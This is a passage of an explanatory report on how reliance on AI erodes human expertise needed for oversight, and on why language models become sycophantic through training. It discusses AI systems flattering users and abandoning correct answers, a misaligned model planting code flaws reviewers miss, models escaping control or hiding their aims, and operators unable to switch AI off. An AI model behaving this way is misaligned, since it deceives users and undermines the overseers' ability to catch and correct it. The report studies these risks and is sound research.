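In a larger study cited by Gan and Gan, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots and found that recent flying predicted how precisely they flew a manual approach better than total experience did. Even manual skills therefore seem to get rusty without practice, although a test that counts only large deviations may not show it.

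### Doctors who find fewer growths

The best-known evidence about modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor watches. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool but still performed some procedures without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they compared procedures done without AI, 795 from the three months before the tool arrived and 648 from the three months after, all by 19 experienced doctors. The share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The uncertainty is wide, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

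Because the study was not randomised, something other than lost skill may have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects critics' published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. If doctors began to save the AI for higher-risk patients, for example, they would find fewer adenomas in the rest without having lost any skill. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. And two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. But advanced growths are rarer, so a study of this size could easily miss a real decline in finding them.

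A Norwegian trial has since looked for the same effect and not found it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

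| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' average detection rate stayed above its starting level in the last phase, mostly because three doctors who had started with below-average rates performed very few procedures in that phase. Once the analysis allows for differences between doctors, the remaining gain almost disappears. Among the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a modest improvement to a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial only narrowly counts against a decline as large as the Polish one.

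Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If so, the Polish decline may have been a temporary change in how doctors look at the screen, which wears off once they stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on AI enough to lose any skill, since they detected no more with it than without it.

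A temporary decline in skill would be better for oversight than a permanent one, but it would still be harmful. If a hospital's AI failed one morning, its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, because they would have been using the AI the day before.

### Learners who skip the practice

Evidence about beginners is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign them to learn with or without AI. Bastani and colleagues did this in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a version set up as a tutor, which gave hints without revealing answers. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant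 do worse on tests* reports that students with the ChatGPT-like program solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17 per cent worse on a test taken without AI. The tutor group solved 127 per cent more practice problems than the textbook group and did about as well on the test.

The tutor therefore prevented the harm, but students who used it did no better on the test, despite doing much better in practice. Teachers who saw only the practice results would have concluded that both AI groups were learning much faster than the other students.

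*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a smaller trial with working adults. The researchers asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a programming library none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with about 67 per cent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The work came out of a programme run by Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and so had no obvious reason to want this result.

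Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers had it write all their code, finished fastest and averaged 39 per cent. Four others repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors, and averaged 24 per cent. Seven asked only conceptual questions, solved their own errors and averaged 65 per cent, almost as high as the group without AI. Two had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners already. The quiz also came straight after a single session, so it doesn't measure how much people with or without AI would remember a month later.

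Some of the apparent harm in such studies may come from lost motivation instead of lost learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults a series of fraction problems. Some participants had an AI assistant that supplied answers on request, until the researchers removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems, while the others solved 74 per cent. But the exclusion rules had probably removed more weak performers from the group without AI. The researchers corrected this in a second experiment with 585 people, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent.

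Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions, so the AI users probably did worse because they had missed a dozen chances to warm up, or because they resented having to work after being given answers. They also had little reason to try hard, since their pay didn't depend on their score. In the second experiment, the losses were concentrated among the 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had AI.

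Several experiments from the second half of 2026 give a similar picture, with smaller harms or none:

- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, against 3.86 for people who had not. They chose whether to ask, so they may have been slower from the start.
- *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports large gains in a board game while AI was available and no reliable gain or loss afterwards. Those who did best with AI tended to do worse without it.
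- *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no harm after researchers removed the AI, and a modest lasting benefit for less educated people. But the follow-up questions came immediately and concerned the same task, so people may only have remembered what the AI told them.

According to an OECD review summarised in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), several studies found that people did better work with generative AI but had no advantage, and sometimes a disadvantage, once they no longer had it.

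Long-term evidence is scarce. Trattner describes a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose, their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse on entrance exams. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the estimate is reliable only if early adopters would otherwise have developed like later ones. A student who was already losing interest in school might have turned to AI for that reason. Still, this is the best evidence so far that the effect can outlast a single session.

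### Who trains the next experts?

Beginners can learn on the job only if someone hires them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment in the United States using payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. There is no such gap among experienced workers.

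The gap has grown from 15 per cent in July 2025, by the same measure. It comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI. Where AI mostly supports workers, employment is flat or rising. This is roughly what we would expect if employers were giving beginners' tasks to AI and keeping the people who could supervise it.

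Critics point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which could have slowed hiring independently of AI. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked, and it persists when they exclude technology firms.

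Other objections are harder to answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations that require similar education, so part of it may reflect a weaker market for graduates in general. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample, which over-represents big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. Other researchers using different data have reached a range of results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

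Even if AI did cause the fall in jobs for people in their early twenties, that fall would reduce the number of experts only slowly. Suppose an expert trains for ten years and then works for 25. If employers cut their intake of beginners by a fifth, the number of experts stays the same for ten years. If employers then notice the problem and restore hiring at once, the number still falls by 8 per cent over the next ten years, because the new recruits take that long to train. A loss of 8 per cent is modest, and a profession that uses AI well may need fewer experts anyway. But a much deeper cut would follow the same timetable, so employers would see no shortage until it was too late to prevent one.

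Employers also have a reason to leave training to others, because a firm that spends years teaching a beginner may lose that person to a rival that spent nothing. Beginners' routine work used to cover part of the cost of training them, but AI can now do much of that work.

Beginners who do get hired may also learn less. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that AI often makes senior engineers faster and better while harming younger workers, who benefit from collaborating with experts. A senior engineer gets a small task done sooner by giving it to an AI system than to a trainee, but the trainee loses both the task and the conversation about it. Hiring figures don't measure this loss. No study has yet linked the decline in entry-level hiring to a measured decline in a profession's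 skill.

### When assistance teaches

AI assistance can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which mathematics hints written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent without help. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

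These results are compatible with the harms in the other studies, because a hint leaves the learner to do the step that builds the skill, while a finished answer removes that step. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) makes the same distinction between handing over a task and handing over the practice that builds a skill. An experienced accountant who lets software add up a column is handing over a task, but a trainee who lets it decide which figures belong in the column loses practice.

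Removing the harm to skills is easier than producing a benefit. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback on how using AI affected their own practice led people to hand over less of the work, but they later performed no better without AI than people who had never had it. A program that only gives hints also has to compete with one that gives answers, and most people in the fraction experiment asked for answers when they could get them.

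### Skills nobody misses

Some skills can fade without harm. Few people regret that engineers no longer use slide rules, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that a large body of research on earlier technologies suggests they did not cause general deskilling. Losing a skill matters more for oversight when checking a task closely resembles doing it. Someone who could never solve a difficult sudoku can check a completed one in a minute. But finding a hidden security flaw in code requires understanding what the code does and how it might go wrong, which takes much the same knowledge as writing the code.

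The main studies say little about this checking ability:

| Study | With AI or automation | Without it | Finding faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | Few errors on autopilot | Hand skills mostly intact, navigation poor | Nearly all noticed a fault, but many followed the faulty instrument |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Not the focus | Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Not tested |
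| Pedersen and colleagues | Less experienced doctors improved | No significant change | Not tested |
| Bastani and colleagues | 48% more practice problems solved | 17% lower test score | Not tested |
| Shen and Tamkin | No significant gain in speed | Quiz score of 50%, against 67% | Widest gap on debugging questions |
| Liu and colleagues | More problems solved | 71% solved, against 77% | Not tested |

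Finding growths without AI is close to the skill a doctor needs to catch what the AI overlooks, but the two are not identical. A doctor's unaided detection rate could fall because she misses more of the obvious growths that the AI would have marked, while she still finds the unusual ones it tends to miss. In that case, the doctor and the AI together would be as safe as before. But if she mainly misses more of the unusual ones, the AI's mistakes would go uncaught. The Polish figures are consistent with either explanation.

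A more direct test would give people flawed AI work and see whether those who had relied on AI for longer were worse at repairing it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a step towards this, in which participants used an AI agent for a data analysis and then had to improve a plan and evaluate a piece of analysis without AI. This let the researchers assess each person's judgement separately from the agent's contribution. Repeating such a test over several years, with some people practising unaided and others not, would show whether the ability fades. Gan and Gan also propose a long-term test, and point out that no existing study isolates the effect of a change in practice on people's later ability to detect errors on their own.

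Even a fully practised expert can't check every AI decision. Bainbridge observed that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the person approving them faces "an impossible task". Lost skill therefore does the most damage where AI is reliable enough for people to stop practising but still makes mistakes that a practised expert would catch.

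## When does lost expertise let a catastrophe through?

Most mistakes that an out-of-practice expert misses do limited harm. A doctor who overlooks a growth endangers one patient, and a colleague may find the growth later. Lost expertise can contribute to a much larger failure in two ways. Reviewers may miss an error or misaligned action by an AI system that affects many people at once. Or an AI service may fail, or become too dangerous to leave running, when nobody is left who can do its work.

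### Experts who follow a wrong machine

Even experts who have lost no skill can miss an AI's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described this bias in aviation and later documented it among doctors who use computer advice.

The review's clearest example is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each image had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product that did not actually exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

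| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did nearly 26 percentage points better than the least experienced when the machine's suggestions were wrong, but less than three points better when they were correct. A hospital that tracked only everyday accuracy would therefore hardly notice if it replaced its experts with novices. The results are fairly direct evidence that skill helps people catch a machine's errors, although the study compared people with different amounts of experience and didn't follow anyone whose skill was declining.

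The very experienced radiologists wrongly rated 54.5 per cent of the images with wrong suggestions, and the inexperienced ones 80.2 per cent. Replacing the experts with novices would therefore increase the number of errors let through by about half. The increase is modest because even the experts missed more than half of the errors. Skill would matter much more in a job where experts catch nearly everything. If experts missed 5 per cent of errors and novices missed 50 per cent, the same replacement would let through ten times as many.

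The figures may be quite different in real hospitals. A useful product would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. Radiologists might trust such a product more and check it less, which would make each error harder to catch. The experiment also compared correct advice with wrong advice, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of correct advice.

A newer experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, also tested readers without AI. Nine readers each checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), once with AI markings and once without. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers judged these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very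 experienced readers it stayed at 19.

These results suggest that enough expertise can protect people from a machine's mistakes, but the study was very small and this part covered only false alarms. A missed aneurysm is more dangerous than a false alarm, which may lead to an unnecessary test. A miss may also be harder for the person reading the scan to correct, because no mark prompts a second look.

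Expertise gave less protection in other studies. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even when they knew the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases.

AI can also reassure people without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A hospital that counted such a reading as a second opinion would overestimate its protection against errors.

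### Supervising code that AI wrote

Unlike a misread scan, which harms one patient, a flaw in widely used software can affect millions of people, and AI now writes much of that software. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, though its engineers still had to approve the code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The team behind Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has gone further, with Claude both writing and reviewing about 90 per cent of the team's code (Osmani, *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, 2026).

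Some of the engineers who supervise this work worry that they may lose the ability to do it. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, 53 of whom were also interviewed. It describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. One employee worried less about losing skills for their own sake than about being unable to use AI safely. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest, with a problem that only someone with experience would have seen.

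More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. But Anthropic's records show that people were stepping in less often. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human turns in a Claude Code session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and the longest run of actions Claude took without human input grew from about 10 to 21.

Other employees were not worried. One admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed, and another doubted that programming would ever return to the way it was before AI. The survey results don't show who is right, because the survey recorded opinions and did not test anyone's skill. Respondents were also not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to reply.

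Since then, the amount of code has grown so much that human review may be limited more by time than by skill. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that the number of changes a day in Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At ten minutes each, reading 30,000 changes would take 625 people a full eight-hour day. The Claude Code team keeps its code in a separate repository but faces similar pressure, so it has machines do most of the reading.

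Before a code change is merged, Claude tests it and a second AI agent reviews it. More agents then look for bugs and vote on each finding, and another check covers security. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team releases changes gradually and can undo them quickly.

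From June to September, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40 per cent. But a team undoes a change only after somebody notices a fault, so the drop is strong evidence about faults that break something quickly, but weak evidence about hidden security holes or flaws that a misaligned model planted on purpose. A human expert would have no chance to catch such a flaw if the classifier had decided that the change didn't need approval.

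The team also says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). A large software project can be too big for any one person to know completely, so this isn't alarming in itself. It matters more in an emergency, when people must quickly work out what a failing system is doing and which parts are safe to switch off.

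A deliberate flaw would probably be harder to find than an honest mistake, because a capable model could choose one that its reviewers were likely to miss. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.

Gradual release and quick reversal protect against most faults in a programming tool. They would not help if a flaw let a model escape the company's control, or if it corrupted the training of later models and nobody noticed for months. This concern is growing because AI companies use AI to build its successors. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026). But no documented case shows an engineer's lost skill leading to such a disaster, so the link is still hypothetical.

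### When the automation hands back control

Lost skill can also matter when the automation stops working, as on Air France Flight 447. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two copilots had to fly by hand at high altitude.

The pilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the standard procedure for that fault. The nose rose more than 10 degrees and the aircraft climbed. Within a minute it was outside the limits of normal flight. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots didn't recognise that the aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The aircraft fell into the sea, and all 228 people on board died.

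The official French inquiry found that neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or to fly it with unreliable speed readings, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Flightglobal reports that the inquiry attributed the pilot's excessive movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock" of the autopilot disconnecting, and said the lack of training made this worse.

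Nobody had taught the copilots this skill, so they had not lost it through disuse. They had little chance to learn it at work because airliners normally cruise on autopilot. The accident fits Bainbridge's warning that automation leaves people to handle the hardest moments with little practice. But other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way and flown on safely, so the fault did not make a crash inevitable. The inquiry also blamed a breakdown in cooperation between the pilots, and nobody can say whether better training alone would have saved the flight.

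An AI failure could be much larger than a single plane crash, because many organisations may depend on the same service and lose it at once. But the copilots had only a few minutes, while a bank or a hospital that lost its AI might have hours or days to find a workaround and call in retired staff. An AI outage would be most dangerous in work that people can't interrupt, such as balancing a power grid.

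Lost skill can also discourage people from switching off a system they no longer trust. Suppose a grid operator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI running the grid is misaligned and will cause 1,000 units of damage. Leaving it on then carries an expected loss of 50. If the staff can run the grid by hand, switching the AI off causes a loss of 10, so the operator does so. If they have lost that ability, switching it off causes blackouts and a loss of 100, so the operator leaves it on. The off switch is then no longer a useful safeguard, even though the AI is no more likely to be misaligned.

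### Knowledge that no manual contains

After a permanent shutdown, people would have to relearn the work, and written records might not be enough. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making a bomb. This is what people know how to do but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the paper's point that people can't pass on such knowledge entirely through documents. If all design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

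The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb, badly misjudged how hard it would be to design, according to an article in The Independent. They expected the difficulty to lie in producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised fellow physicist Edward Teller against joining the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

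If such able physicists could misjudge how much practical skill a task needed, an employer easily could too. The Anthropic employee who expected lost skills to return may well be right about people who once had them, but a profession would be much worse off if its last skilled members had retired.

The comparison with AI has limits. Most people would be glad if the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons disappeared, but losing the ability to run a water supply would be a disaster. Also, no one has seen full uninvention happen, partly because governments work to prevent it. When the United States stopped test explosions, its weapons laboratories used simulation and other experiments to maintain their expertise.

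AI may also preserve some tacit knowledge. A trained model can perform tasks that nobody has fully described in writing, and an organisation could keep an older model as a backup. The backup would help if the main service broke down, but not if people had to switch off the main service because of a flaw that both models shared.

### If AI checks better than people

All of this assumes that human checking is worth keeping. If AI catches more errors than people do, a decline in human skill may do very little harm, and insisting on human review could make things worse.

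AI has quickly caught up with expert judgement in forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares professional forecasters with AI bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. ForecastBench, a separate comparison, also found that AI had probably matched the best human forecasters. Four of the ten Metaculus professionals still beat every bot, but it is no longer safe to assume that a skilled person's judgement is better than a machine's.

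But forecasting questions eventually have known answers, so the scores show which bots to trust. The choice matters, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, while the ten best were almost level with them. There are no such scores to show whether a model is hiding its aims, or whether a safeguard will hold in a crisis that has never happened.

A weaker checker can also be worth keeping if it makes different mistakes from the stronger one. Suppose an AI catches 95 of 100 flaws and a person catches 80, including three of the five the AI missed. Together they catch 98. A person who just confirms the AI's verdict adds nothing, however skilled they are, and the mammogram study suggests that this can easily happen.

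AI checkers can have the same problem with each other. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, points out that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude, which also wrote most of the code. In the developer's own logs, a different model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already passed.

This is one person's experience. The developer may have used the second model mostly on difficult changes, and another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. Still, the experience is a reason not to treat votes by several copies of one model as independent opinions.

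However, another AI model found the bugs in these logs. This is evidence for using different models to check each other, but not much evidence about whether people need to keep their coding skills. Human expertise matters more when the models disagree and somebody has to decide which one to trust. A test can often settle a disagreement about an ordinary bug, but it may not settle whether a model has deceived its testers. A third model may not help either, because it may have learned the same habits from similar training, or may agree with whatever the person asking already believes.

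This kind of judgement may need fewer experts than reading every line of code did, but those experts would need to understand how the tests work and what the tests could miss. It isn't clear that people can learn this without doing the work themselves. The security engineer at Anthropic could see that Claude's clever proposal was dangerous, but a successor who had only approved Claude's code might not notice the danger.

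## Why do AI systems tell people what they want to hear?

People who can no longer check an AI system's work may ask another AI system for a second opinion. That opinion is of little use if the second system tends to agree with whoever is asking. A sycophantic system may give up a correct answer when the user objects, repeat the user's opinion, praise poor work or endorse bad conduct.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that commercial assistants tell people what they want to hear. It covered five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When told that its answer didn't seem right and asked if it was sure, one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27 per cent. Assistants also gave more favourable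 comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often discussed it as that poet's work, although they could name the real author when asked.

Measuring how often models endorse bad conduct requires a different kind of test, because there is no correct answer to compare with. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Cheng and colleagues built from an online forum where people recount a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Some posts come from people the forum judged to be at fault, and the test records how often a model excuses them. Other disputes appear twice, told once from each side, which shows whether a model supports whoever is telling the story.

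Sycophancy is different from politeness, because an assistant can politely tell a user that their business plan will fail. A sycophantic assistant leaves this out or praises the plan.

Sycophancy also differs from a justified change of mind. Suppose an assistant is 90 per cent sure of an answer, and users object to 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones. An objection then lowers the chance that the answer is right from 90 to 69 per cent. The assistant should become less confident and perhaps check its work, but the answer is still probably right. If the user points out a real mistake, the assistant should change its answer.

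### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Preference training comes next, and the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works like this:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Sometimes an AI model does the comparing.
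2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, or reward.
3. The developer adjusts the assistant so that it produces answers with higher rewards, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

Nobody in this process has to want a flatterer. Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds and asks how long to take them. The assistant can give one of two answers, one that goes along with the mistake and one that corrects it. Raters who see both prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because the correction seems curt. Reward models commonly turn such preferences into rewards with this formula, in which *r* is an answer's reward:

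Pr(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A preference of 60 per cent means that the agreeing answer earns 0.41 more than the correction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next in an idealised version of the training. The chance of each answer changes in proportion to e^(βr), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. In this example, each unit of β multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by 1.5. If the assistant gave that answer 30 per cent of the time before preference training, the chance afterwards is:

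| Strength of training (β) | If 60% of raters prefer agreement | If 60% of raters prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.7% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore become nearly uniform behaviour in the assistant. The same process almost eliminates sycophancy if raters lean slightly the other way. It has little effect if the assistant hardly ever agreed with the mistake to begin with. If the assistant initially agreed 0.1 per cent of the time, a β of 5 would raise that only to about 0.8 per cent.

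When there are more than two possible answers, it matters how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, as well as which one they prefer. Suppose an assistant can either agree with the user or give one of ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer agreement to each of nine corrections 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth correction is so clear that they prefer it to agreement 99 per cent of the time. Raters choose agreement in most comparisons, but the average reward for a correction is slightly higher, so training makes the assistant less sycophantic.

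Sharma and colleagues found something similar in the reward model for Claude 2. It scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time, but it usually scored a correction that explained why the user was wrong higher than the sycophantic answer. For the misconceptions that were hardest to recognise as false, it still scored the sycophantic answer above the explained correction 45 per cent of the time.

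Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on publicly available reward models. For each of many questions in which the user held a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy became more common on the questions where agreement earned more and less common on the others.

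Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. If the second reason matters, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

### How much do human ratings explain?

Sharma and colleagues looked for a bias towards agreement in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had collected. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and some forms of sycophancy increased during it. Yet when the researchers used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to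 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often.

Yang and colleagues studied three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They gave every copy three tests of sycophancy, which allowed nine comparisons of scores before and after preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were already at least 92 per cent of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

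Fine-tuning also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. Yang and colleagues used the models' internal activity to estimate how sycophantic each dataset was, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from fine-tuning. These datasets tended to involve personas and cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad".

However, more capable models that had gone through preference training had written much of the fine-tuning data. A small model could therefore pick up a habit that began with human raters, even if its own preference training added little. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence and that larger models may behave differently.

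*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined human ratings of AI answers in three datasets. In one from Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on competing answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was deserved.

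The exceptions depended on who the raters were and what they were asked to do. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So raters don't share a general preference for flattery, but a developer could still train a model to flatter users by relying on ratings that reward it.

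AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because they seemed likely to make an AI judge reward agreement. They then trained a small model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Values picked at random moved sycophancy in both directions, so the experiment shows that a well-meant instruction can increase sycophancy, but not that most do.

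The evidence supports the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, but not the common view that human ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. Their theory explains when preference training strengthens an existing tendency. It doesn't explain where the tendency comes from, and at least in small models, most of it seems to be present before that training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

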